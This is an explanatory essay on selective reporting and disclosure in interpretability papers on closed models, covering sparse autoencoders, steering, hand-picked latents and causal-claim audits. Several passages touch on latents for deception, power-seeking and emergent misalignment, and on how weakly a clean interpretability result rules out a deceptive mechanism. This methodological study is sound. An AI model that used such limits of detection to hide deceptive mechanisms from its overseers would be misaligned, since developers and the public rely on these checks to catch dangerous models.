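# Selective Reporting and Disclosure Standards for Interpretability Claims on Proprietary Models

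## What an interpretability paper on a closed model reports, and what it leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal quantities in a neural network represent and how they combine to produce an output. Some of its best-known results come from companies studying their own commercial models, which are proprietary, or closed. Only the developer of a closed model can inspect its weights (the numbers that training sets) or the internal values it computes as it runs. Everyone else has to decide how much to believe from a paper with some examples, some charts, a few statistics and perhaps an interactive website.

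In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic described millions of internal features they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to deception or to flattery. The team withheld the model's size and left the units off certain plots, for what they called safety and competitive reasons. To see what else a paper like this might leave out, a reader has to know what the method produces along the way.

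### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Attention modules move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each token separately. The individual units in an MLP layer are called neurons.

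A feature is a concept or property that researchers claim a model represents internally, such as the colour red or a bug in a piece of code. Early work repeatedly found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated features, rather than the one neuron per feature that researchers had hoped for. The most famous example, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

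Superposition became the leading explanation for why single neurons look like a jumble. The hypothesis is that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere with each other only a little, as long as few are present at once. Any single neuron then takes part in many features.

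*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. Other work in 2026 has also challenged the hypothesis. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that plain neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the learned units discussed below. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which attributes the tangled neurons of that early image model to architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal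 and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar case for language models. If these papers are right, some of the methods described below may prove unnecessary, although the Claude 3 Sonnet results rely on them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on activations from one place in the model. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. Templeton's team used activations from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet.

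Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector **x** and computes one number for each learned unit *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a unit is off when its weighted sum falls below zero. These learned units are latents, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Many papers, including the one by Templeton and colleagues, call the latents "features". This uses one word for both a unit that training produced and the concept someone thinks it represents, when a paper has to show that the two match.

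The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Each latent owns one direction, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by how active it is. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

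$$\mathrm{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i d_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first sum runs over the numbers in the activation vector and gives the reconstruction error, the squared distance between **x** and its reconstruction. The second sum is the sparsity penalty, which adds up each active latent's strength multiplied by *d*ᵢ, the length of that latent's decoder direction. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error (the Sonnet team used 5). Without *d*ᵢ, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions to compensate.

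The loss formula doesn't measure meaning, so a dictionary can achieve a low loss and still contain latents that nobody can make sense of. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for what they want. They trained three dictionaries, the largest with 33,554,432 latents, and each latent is a direction that training leaves unlabeled.

### Labels, and how to test them

To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the latent activates, and read the passages. A person or another language model then writes a short description that fits them. Templeton and colleagues used two public text collections and printed examples from the twenty passages that activated each latent most strongly. They also collected random passages from bands of activation strength between zero and the maximum. For latent 31164353 in the largest dictionary,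 the top passages were essentially all about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the latent was labeled accordingly. Weaker activations included passages about similar bridges and other monuments. A label based only on the top passages therefore describes a latent's strongest activations and can greatly oversimplify the weaker ones.

A label also doesn't show whether the model uses the latent, since a latent could in principle respond reliably to a topic and have no effect. Researchers test this by steering. At every token, they split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value, add the error back unchanged, and run the remaining layers. If the label is right, the output should change to match. When the researchers set the bridge latent to ten times its observed maximum, Sonnet's replies identified the speaker as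 the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set a "code error" latent to three times its maximum, Sonnet printed an error message for code that had no bug. The researchers choose the strength, though. They typically tried values between minus ten and plus ten times the maximum, found that the useful value varied from latent to latent, and got nonsense at extremes such as a hundred times the maximum. Published steering results usually come after researchers have tried several strengths.

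A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a model's activations using a small number of active latents, so its latents describe the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder, which also uses a small number of active latents, is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the latents at one layer contribute to the predicted output of that MLP layer and of every later one. Researchers use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show which latents influenced each other and the output on a single prompt.

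### Selective reporting

Reporting is selective, whatever the motive, when the published results are a subset of what the researchers obtained, whoever chose the subset could have known how the results came out, and readers do not get enough information to work out what the rest looked like. If readers do get that information, leaving results out is ordinary editing, which every paper needs.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition from a neighbouring field, the study of explanations such as "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan". It calls an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first, by a stated criterion, among all the explanations a stated procedure could produce. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that €10,000 more income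 and two more years of work would have secured the loan. The lender leaves out that identifying as male would also have secured it, despite a declared preference for explanations with fewer changes.

It's hard to hold an interpretability paper to that standard, because nobody promises in advance to rank 34 million latents and report the top one, so there is no rule to break. A rule announced afterwards does not help much either, as Hinns and colleagues show with five possible explanations for another loan refusal. When these are ranked by number of changes, the top one mentions gender. A provider who would rather not mention gender can switch to a standard distance measure, under which an explanation that does not involve gender narrowly ranks first, with a score of −1.025 against −1.044.

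Selective reporting in interpretability papers takes four forms: hand-picked examples, missing denominators, missing quality statistics and unpublished failures. All four can happen without anyone being dishonest.

The most visible part of an interpretability paper is its hand-picked examples. Templeton and colleagues introduce their method with four latents and say they chose them for their straightforward interpretations, not as a representative sample. This was reasonable, because they wanted a language model to grade how well the labels fit, and that grading is more reliable when the concept is clear. A paper also has room for only dozens of latents out of millions, so it makes sense to show ones that readers can follow, but readers will be misled if they take those latents as typical.

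A success count means very little without a denominator, the number of latents, prompts or experiments tried. Without one, a reader can't distinguish seven successes in eight attempts from seven in two hundred. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compare steering with latents to a simpler method, using seven cases in which steering with a latent had already worked. They don't report how many cases had failed. Because of this selection, the simpler method could match latent steering or do worse, but could not do better. They do call the comparison qualitative, and warn that the simpler method's failures do not show it to be useless in general. The innocent explanation for the missing count is that researchers don't keep a tally during exploratory work. They try a latent, turn the strength up, lose interest and try another, and might struggle to say what counted as an attempt.

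Missing quality statistics are harder to notice, because a reader has to know that such statistics exist. They describe the dictionary as a whole, including how closely it reproduces the activations and how many of its latents never activate. Barez and colleagues also want papers to report duplicated latents and how much the dictionary changes when it is trained from a different random seed. Often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. A paper may omit these figures because they take a lot of compute (checking the effect of the seed means training the dictionary again), or because different methods use incompatible measures and no one has settled which to report. Some figures might also reveal facts about the model that the developer wants to keep private.

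*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that negative results, failed replications and partial results often do not fit into a paper and end up buried in forum threads, chat servers and private correspondence. Failed experiments are also awkward to write up because the cause may be a bug. When papers do include them, the account can be very short. The Sonnet team mention in one sentence that a different sparsity penalty improved their proxy measures but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they did not know. That result deserves more space because it bears on how far the proxy measures can be trusted. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete slices of data and reporting the negative cases, but note that the field has no widely enforced standard requiring this.

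### Why closed weights change the problem

All four omissions also occur in work on open models, but there readers can often check for themselves what was left out. Researchers have published dictionaries for open models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A reader who doubts that ten examples from one of these are representative can sample a hundred latents at random and read what activates them, count the latents that never activate, or steer with fifty and record how many work. These checks take some time and computing. Readers of a paper on a closed model can't run them and can only ask the developer for the missing numbers.

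In a more recent post on Anthropic's blog, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This example is as hand-picked as the Golden Gate Bridge one, but Llama's weights are public, so a sceptic can load the model and inspect that neuron and its neighbours. For latent 31164353 in Sonnet, a sceptic outside Anthropic has only the text examples that Anthropic put online.

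Critics also lack access to closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) admired Goodfire's work on neurons but regretted that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to labs' models with non-public architectures. If neurons in those models are just as readable, the case for learned dictionaries is weaker, but only the developers can check.

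Access is no cure-all. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure struggles to detect cherry-picking, because legitimate explanations already differ from one another by more than the cherry-picking changes the usual quality scores. Their setting is far from a language model, so the result carries over only by analogy. Still, a reader of an interpretability paper mostly does not need to prove that anybody hid anything. The reader needs the missing number, and that is much easier to supply than a verdict on someone's motives. The questions to ask, in a sensible order, are these:

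1. What kind of claim is it? One good example can show that a latent for some concept exists. It can't show that most latents are interpretable.
2. How did the authors choose the latents they show, and did they fix the rule before looking?
3. How well does the dictionary reproduce the model's activations, how much worse does the model predict text when it runs on the reconstruction, and how many latents are dead?
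4. Out of latents drawn at random, what share can anyone interpret?
5. If the authors trace circuits, on how many prompts did the tracing fail?
6. What else did they try that did not work, and would a simpler method have done as well?
7. If there is a public feature browser (a web page of text examples for each latent), what can an outsider check with it?
8. When the finding reappears in a system card, the report that a developer publishes on releasing a model, how much of this information comes along?
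9. Where the authors withheld something, what harm would publishing it do?
10. How does the paper fare against a fixed checklist of the kind that other sciences use, and what does the reader still have to take on trust?

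## Deciding what kind of claim is being made

An interpretability paper on a closed model usually makes several kinds of claim. Nearly every finding is a claim of existence, prevalence, causation, coverage or absence, and evidence that settles one kind can be useless for another.

| Claim | Example | Least evidence it needs | Omission that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The dictionary has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge." | One latent, shown at weak activations as well as strong ones, that fits its label better than chance would allow | The weak activations, or the comparison with chance |
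| Prevalence | "Most latents stand for one recognisable concept." | A random sample from the whole dictionary, with the failures counted | How the authors chose the sample, or how large it was |
| Causation | "This latent makes the model talk about the bridge." | A change to the latent inside the model, compared with the same change to random latents | The attempts that did not work, or the random comparison |
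| Coverage | "The dictionary captures most of what the model computes." | A measure of how well the model works when the dictionary stands in for the original activations | The part that the dictionary fails to reproduce |
| Absence | "The model has no mechanism for deceiving users." | A test of how often the method finds such mechanisms in models that do have them | The rate at which the method misses them |

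Claims are best classified one sentence at a time. Templeton and colleagues say they present the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others only to show that interpretable latents exist, and they leave the claim that most are interpretable to a later section. The first item in their list of key results is harder to classify: "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." This could be true without holding in most cases, just as "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't. The evidence also comes from only one large model. When a sentence doesn't include "some", "most" or a number, it is safest to read it as meaning "some".

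Existence claims are the easiest to support, but they still need evidence, because a few latents in a dictionary of 33 million may fit a given concept by chance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written label predicts a latent's activity, can be high even on random structure. A latent's existence also implies little about behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking, but warn that a model can know about lies without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so.

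### Case studies as existence proofs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give the best-known defence of hand-picked examples. They used attribution graphs to study a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it, and they call their cases a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They still consider such qualitative work the best test of a method, just as discoveries are the best test of a microscope.

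Their poetry experiment is the strongest example of the defence. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers tested whether the model improvised until the last word or chose the rhyme in advance. The attribution graph showed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also injected a latent for "green", the line ended in "green". The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

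If the rival theory is that Haiku never chooses a rhyme before reaching it, one clear counterexample refutes the theory. It doesn't matter how many other poems the researchers looked at or why they picked this one.

How often Haiku plans is a separate question, with weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but did not report the number of poems. In the other half, the dictionary may have lacked the relevant latents, or the model may not have planned. They also injected planned words into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. That figure measures how often an injected plan controls the ending, not how often Haiku plans without intervention.

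### From one couplet to what models do

The defence only covers claims that something exists, and several sentences in the same paper claim more than that. The introduction states that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps in its head. This is a claim about frequency, which can't rest on a sample that the authors call biased, from a method that gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The discussion makes a claim about "models" in general, that they "think ahead" about their goals, based on two examples from one model.

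Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), goes further, stating that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". It qualifies the findings listed before and after this one with "sometimes" and "on occasion", but leaves the planning claim unqualified. It also omits that planned words turned up in only about half of the poems. It does mention that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, but that caveat about coverage doesn't tell a reader how common planning is. The press account, TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, presents the rabbit couplet as evidence against the view that AI models are just sophisticated autocomplete.

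Researchers can test the general version of the claim on open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied the Qwen-3 family, mainly models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen was also a core contributor to the Haiku paper.) It counts something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. The 14-billion-parameter model met this standard on easy cases, such as choosing "an" over "a" because "accountant" was coming. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

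Before trying the newline experiment on four open models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin (2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*) split the original finding into three claims: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the newline, and latents for the planned word are active there before the line begins. Only the first held up. The position was at or next to the last token before the rhyme, where a model that improvises could also be steered. Jacopin then replaced the newline's entire activations, at every layer, with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

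None of this refutes the Haiku result. The open models are small, and Jacopin had to find latents by the words they promote, a method that could miss a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition. But "Haiku planned this rhyme" and "language models plan their rhymes" need separate evidence. Even careful researchers blur the two claims. Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen-3, which is much stronger than what they report for couplets.

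### What an intervention shows

Causal claims cause the most trouble because they often rest on a real experiment but go further than its results support. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. Certain activations may predict refusal even if the model doesn't use them to refuse. If changing them changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect under the conditions tested, but this doesn't make them *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might do the same job. Claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activations had been different need even stronger assumptions.

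Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported in 53.5% of cases, or 47% under stricter coding. The rate was almost identical in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. The estimate is uncertain because a language model did most of the coding, and when seven models repeated it the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding rules also treat "encodes" as one of the strongest causal words, while the paper's checklist for researchers classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to take the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

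In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) describe the problem as confusing validation with identification. Validation shows that an intervention had the expected effect, while identification explains why that effect points to a particular mechanism and not another. Their main example is an illusion that Makelov and colleagues (2024) described in patching, where researchers copy part of the activations from one prompt into the model's run on another.

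A toy version needs only two numbers. Suppose a layer holds the pair (*a*, *b*), and the output depends on *b* alone. On prompt 1 the pair is (−1, 0) and on prompt 2 it is (1, 0). Copying the whole pair from prompt 2 into prompt 1 does nothing to the output, because *b* is 0 on both. Now suppose a researcher copies only the part that lies along the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_1 + \left[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_2-\mathbf{x}_1)\right]\mathbf{v} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

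The researcher is wrong to conclude from the output's jump from 0 to 1 that the model uses the diagonal to tell the prompts apart. The number *a* differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, while *b* affects the output but is the same for every prompt. The patch created the connection between them, so the experiment validated that the patch changes the output but did not identify a mechanism the model uses on its own.

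Steering has a similar limitation. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that the latent's direction has an effect, but not that the latent is one of the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the latents in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Missing experimental details can weaken even the modest causal claim. Jacopin notes that Lindsey and colleagues did not report a numerical steering strength for the poem experiment. In Jacopin's runs, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and changing the injected latent in one setup raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. Random latents also had their largest effect at the final token, so the position of the peak was partly generic, though without that comparison it would have looked like a finding about rhyme.

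### Lin and Liu's audit and disclosure norm

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers, including the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, on four dimensions. One coder did this first audit. Two people then coded 30 papers independently, and the last two columns show how well they agreed. Cohen's κ corrects raw agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Ten papers | Claude 3 Sonnet paper | Raw agreement, 30 papers | κ |
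|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Type of claim in the abstract | 8 implicitly causal; 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis | Implicitly causal (III) | 80% | 0.56 |
| B. Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section; 6 with partial discussion; 4 with no explicit statement | No explicit statement (III) | 57% | 0.26 |
| C. Test that could prove the claim wrong | 0 with a test; 3 with a partial check; 7 with none | None (No) | 77% | 0.52 |
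| D. Validation score used in place of assumptions | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no | Yes | 77% | 0.43 |

In the larger audit, 19 papers were a "yes" on dimension D when disagreements were settled in the papers' favour by using the stricter label, and 26 were otherwise. The 19 include all six papers on sparse autoencoders.

The audit has weaknesses. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and they acknowledge that the counts therefore don't estimate how common the problem is in the field. The two coders also worked from titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, so they could hardly have found a dedicated assumptions section in the main text. Yet Lin and Liu treat the absence of such a section in all 30 papers as their most robust result. The ten-paper audit, which searched main texts, is better evidence on this point. Lin and Liu also misdescribe an earlier Anthropic study of a small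 one-layer transformer as being about GPT-2.

The codes for the Sonnet paper are mostly fair, with two qualifications. First, one version's abstract states that safety-related latents "causally influence model outputs when manipulated". This claim is explicitly causal and seems to belong in category II, though it is narrow and the steering experiments support it. Second, the same abstract says that the team lacks rigorous methods for checking whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations. This is a candid statement of the identification gap, but it doesn't list the assumptions or test any of them.

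Lin and Liu want authors of causal claims to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it.
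5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering by inviting engineers to drop causal vocabulary. They also concede that authors could fill an assumptions section with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to watch for it. The norm is attractive for closed models because a developer can state its assumptions without revealing anything about the weights. But it covers only causal claims, and a paper could follow all five steps and still show only the latents on which steering worked.

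### Coverage and absence

A coverage claim needs a number for the whole dictionary, and good examples can't provide one, however many there are. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they don't claim high coverage.

A low detection rate limits what anyone can conclude when a method finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects such mechanisms 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A developer that cites a clean result when releasing a model therefore has to publish the detection rate too. Lindsey and colleagues expect that if their present methods found no problems, this would justify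 only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

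## Checking how the illustrative features were chosen

Readers tend to remember an interpretability paper for the few latents it names. How well those latents represent the rest of the dictionary depends on how the researchers found them.

### How researchers find latents to show

Nobody can read through 34 million latents, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which latents activated most strongly on a particular token. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were the famous Golden Gate Bridge latent, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

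A search like this only finds latents for concepts that somebody thought of and could put into words, so it is likely to miss a latent that responds to an odd mixture of things with no name. Labels add to the bias. The team used labels written by a language model to see at a glance what each latent seemed to represent, and researchers have little reason to look further at a latent with a muddled label. The top passages then show the chosen latent at its best, because latents are usually cleanest where they activate most strongly.

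The team also combined prompts, keeping latents that were active on all of them and dropping any that were active on "negative" prompts about something else. In one search with images, they looked for latents that were active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge but not on one of Taylor Swift. This is a sensible way to find a specific latent, but the same prompts can't also serve as evidence that the latent is specific, because any latent that survives the filter will look specific on them.

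Another method is to rank latents by attribution, which estimates how much each one pushes the model towards one next word over another. The team asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and looked for latents that favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, so a search by activation would probably have missed it. The team calls this example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison words, the method sometimes found latents for trivia questions or places in general, and on some other prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps. Templeton and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried.

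A stated rule makes a selection easier to judge. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o, filtered latents by their steering effect, kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour, and showed steering results for all 10. Readers can therefore tell that these latents were chosen for their extreme effect on misaligned behaviour.

### What a hundred good examples say about the rest

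About 65% of the latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary were dead, which leaves roughly 11.7 million live ones. Suppose that only one live latent in 100,000 had a clean interpretation:

$$33{,}554{,}432 \times 0.35 \approx 11{,}700{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{11{,}700{,}000}{100{,}000} = 117$$

If only 0.001% of the live latents were interpretable, there would still be about 117 excellent examples, enough to fill a long paper. If half were interpretable, there would be nearly six million, and the paper could look the same. When researchers are good at searching, well-chosen examples can't distinguish a dictionary that is 50% interpretable from one that is 0.001% interpretable.

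Ten latents drawn at random give better evidence of how common clean latents are than a hundred hand-picked ones. If all ten were clean, the true rate would be at least 74% with 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

The Sonnet paper's test of concept lists, rather than its showcase, makes the one-in-100,000 scenario very unlikely. Templeton and colleagues took lists of concepts, such as the London boroughs, and checked how many had a latent of their own. For each concept, they took the five latents most active at the end of a short prompt, had Sonnet write a description of each, and asked a person whether any description picked out that concept. In the largest dictionary, they found latents for about 60% of the boroughs, although Sonnet could name them all. If the whole dictionary had only 117 clean latents, it would be a huge coincidence for so many to be for London boroughs. The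 test is informative because the researchers chose the list before looking for latents and counted the concepts they didn't find. But 60% is a share of concepts, not of latents, so the test doesn't show what the millions of other latents do.

Outsiders can get some idea of what the chosen examples leave out by repeating the exercise on an open model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, and they had trouble distinguishing latents on similar themes. Their conclusions apply to Sonnet only if different models learn similar latents, which they say they had to assume.

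### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The bridge latent appears alongside latents for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, the four that the Sonnet team say are not representative. To test the labels, the team wrote a rubric for how well a label fits the text that activates the latent:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The label relates to the passage only vaguely, or not near the highlighted words |
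| 2 | The label relates loosely to the highlighted words, or to the text near them |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family as Sonnet, scored how well roughly 1,000 activations of each latent fit its label, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. Passages that activated a latent strongly all fit its label very well, but the scores fell as the activations got weaker. For example, the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation might mean the model is unsure or the idea is only related, that the dictionary might separate concepts imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

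Critics on an online forum objected that a latent's top examples don't represent everything it responds to. Weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones, and as the critics read the published chart, the passage at the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent's median activation was unrelated to the bridge. If they read it correctly, the label misdescribes most of what the latent responds to.

Templeton and colleagues had already answered this in the paper. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they had seen that rounding these down to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argue that high specificity matters most for the largest activations, because these affect the model's behaviour the most.

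This is a good argument about single activations but a weaker one about totals. Suppose 95% of a latent's activations are at a tenth of its maximum and 5% are at eight tenths. Each strong activation adds eight times as much to the reconstruction as a weak one, but the weak ones together supply about 70% of the total (0.095 out of 0.135). Only Anthropic can check whether the bridge latent looks like this. The paper's data also suggest that activation strength is a poor guide to influence. On two prompts, the correlation between how active latents were and how much removing them changed the output was only about 0.12. That figure compares different latents, so it doesn't refute a claim about the strong and weak activations of a single latent, but the claim needs more support than the paper gives it.

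Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, provide evidence relevant to both positions, using dictionaries for a very small open model. They showed a judge five passages, four of which activated a latent at similar strength, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Human judges (the authors themselves) were right 65% of the time across 56 latents, and 78% on the strongest activations. Language models also did worse on weak activations but still well above chance, so weak activations often have a meaning. In another version, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. When one of the weakest passages was placed among four of the strongest, a language model picked it out 51% of the time, so the meaning of weak activations is often visibly different from that of strong ones.

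The critics are right about the name, although it can hold for strong activations, as the authors argue. A precise claim would specify the activation strength above which the latent means the bridge, and how often the latent reaches that strength. The steering demonstration doesn't help here because it uses ten times the observed maximum, which is far outside the disputed range.

### Specificity and sensitivity

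All of this concerns specificity, how often the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity runs the other way and measures how often the latent is active when the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

(Statisticians would call the first quantity precision. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.) A latent can do perfectly on one quantity and badly on the other. For example, a "deception" latent might activate only on deception but miss 80% of cases. A collection of passages that activate the latent would not reveal this, because it would not include the cases the latent missed.

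Specificity is fairly easy to measure, since researchers can collect passages where the latent is active and grade them. To measure sensitivity, they need passages where the concept is present, including those where the latent is inactive. Rare concepts hardly ever turn up in ordinary text, and passages that researchers write themselves may be unusually obvious examples. When a latent fails to activate, the cause may be the latent itself or a label that is too broad. These difficulties disappear on synthetic data, because the researchers put the features there themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features, matches each latent to its closest feature and computes specificity and sensitivity directly, which researchers can't do for a real language model because they don't have a list of its true features.

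Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble quantifying sensitivity. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Sonnet in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active each time. This is impressive evidence that the latent works across languages, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about the easiest test possible.

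Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a harder test, with the caveat that readers should treat the results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text for each of the four showcase concepts and rated their relevance from 0 to 10. Even in about 20 million tokens, too few snippets were relevant to test the bridge latent. The other three latents were inactive on most snippets rated 9 or 10. The brain sciences latent did not activate on a passage about the growth of axons in the central nervous system, and the tourist attractions latent did not activate on one about Angkor Wat. Each of the three ranked in at least the top 10% of all latents for sensitivity to its concept, but far from first. A different latent, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept.

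The update suggests that several latents may together represent a broad concept. For instance, it reports one that tends to activate near the word "brain" where the brain sciences latent often doesn't. If latents do share the topic this way, the dictionary may represent it better than any one latent does, but a reader who took the showcase label at face value would still expect the brain sciences latent to activate on brain science in general.

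Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a latent's sensitivity without using labels. They collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, including 10 that are among its strongest, and ask a language model to write 10 similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. For their test, they randomly sampled 10,000 latents from a public dictionary of about a million for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 were usable, because the rest activated too rarely or stopped activating on their own passages when these were shortened.

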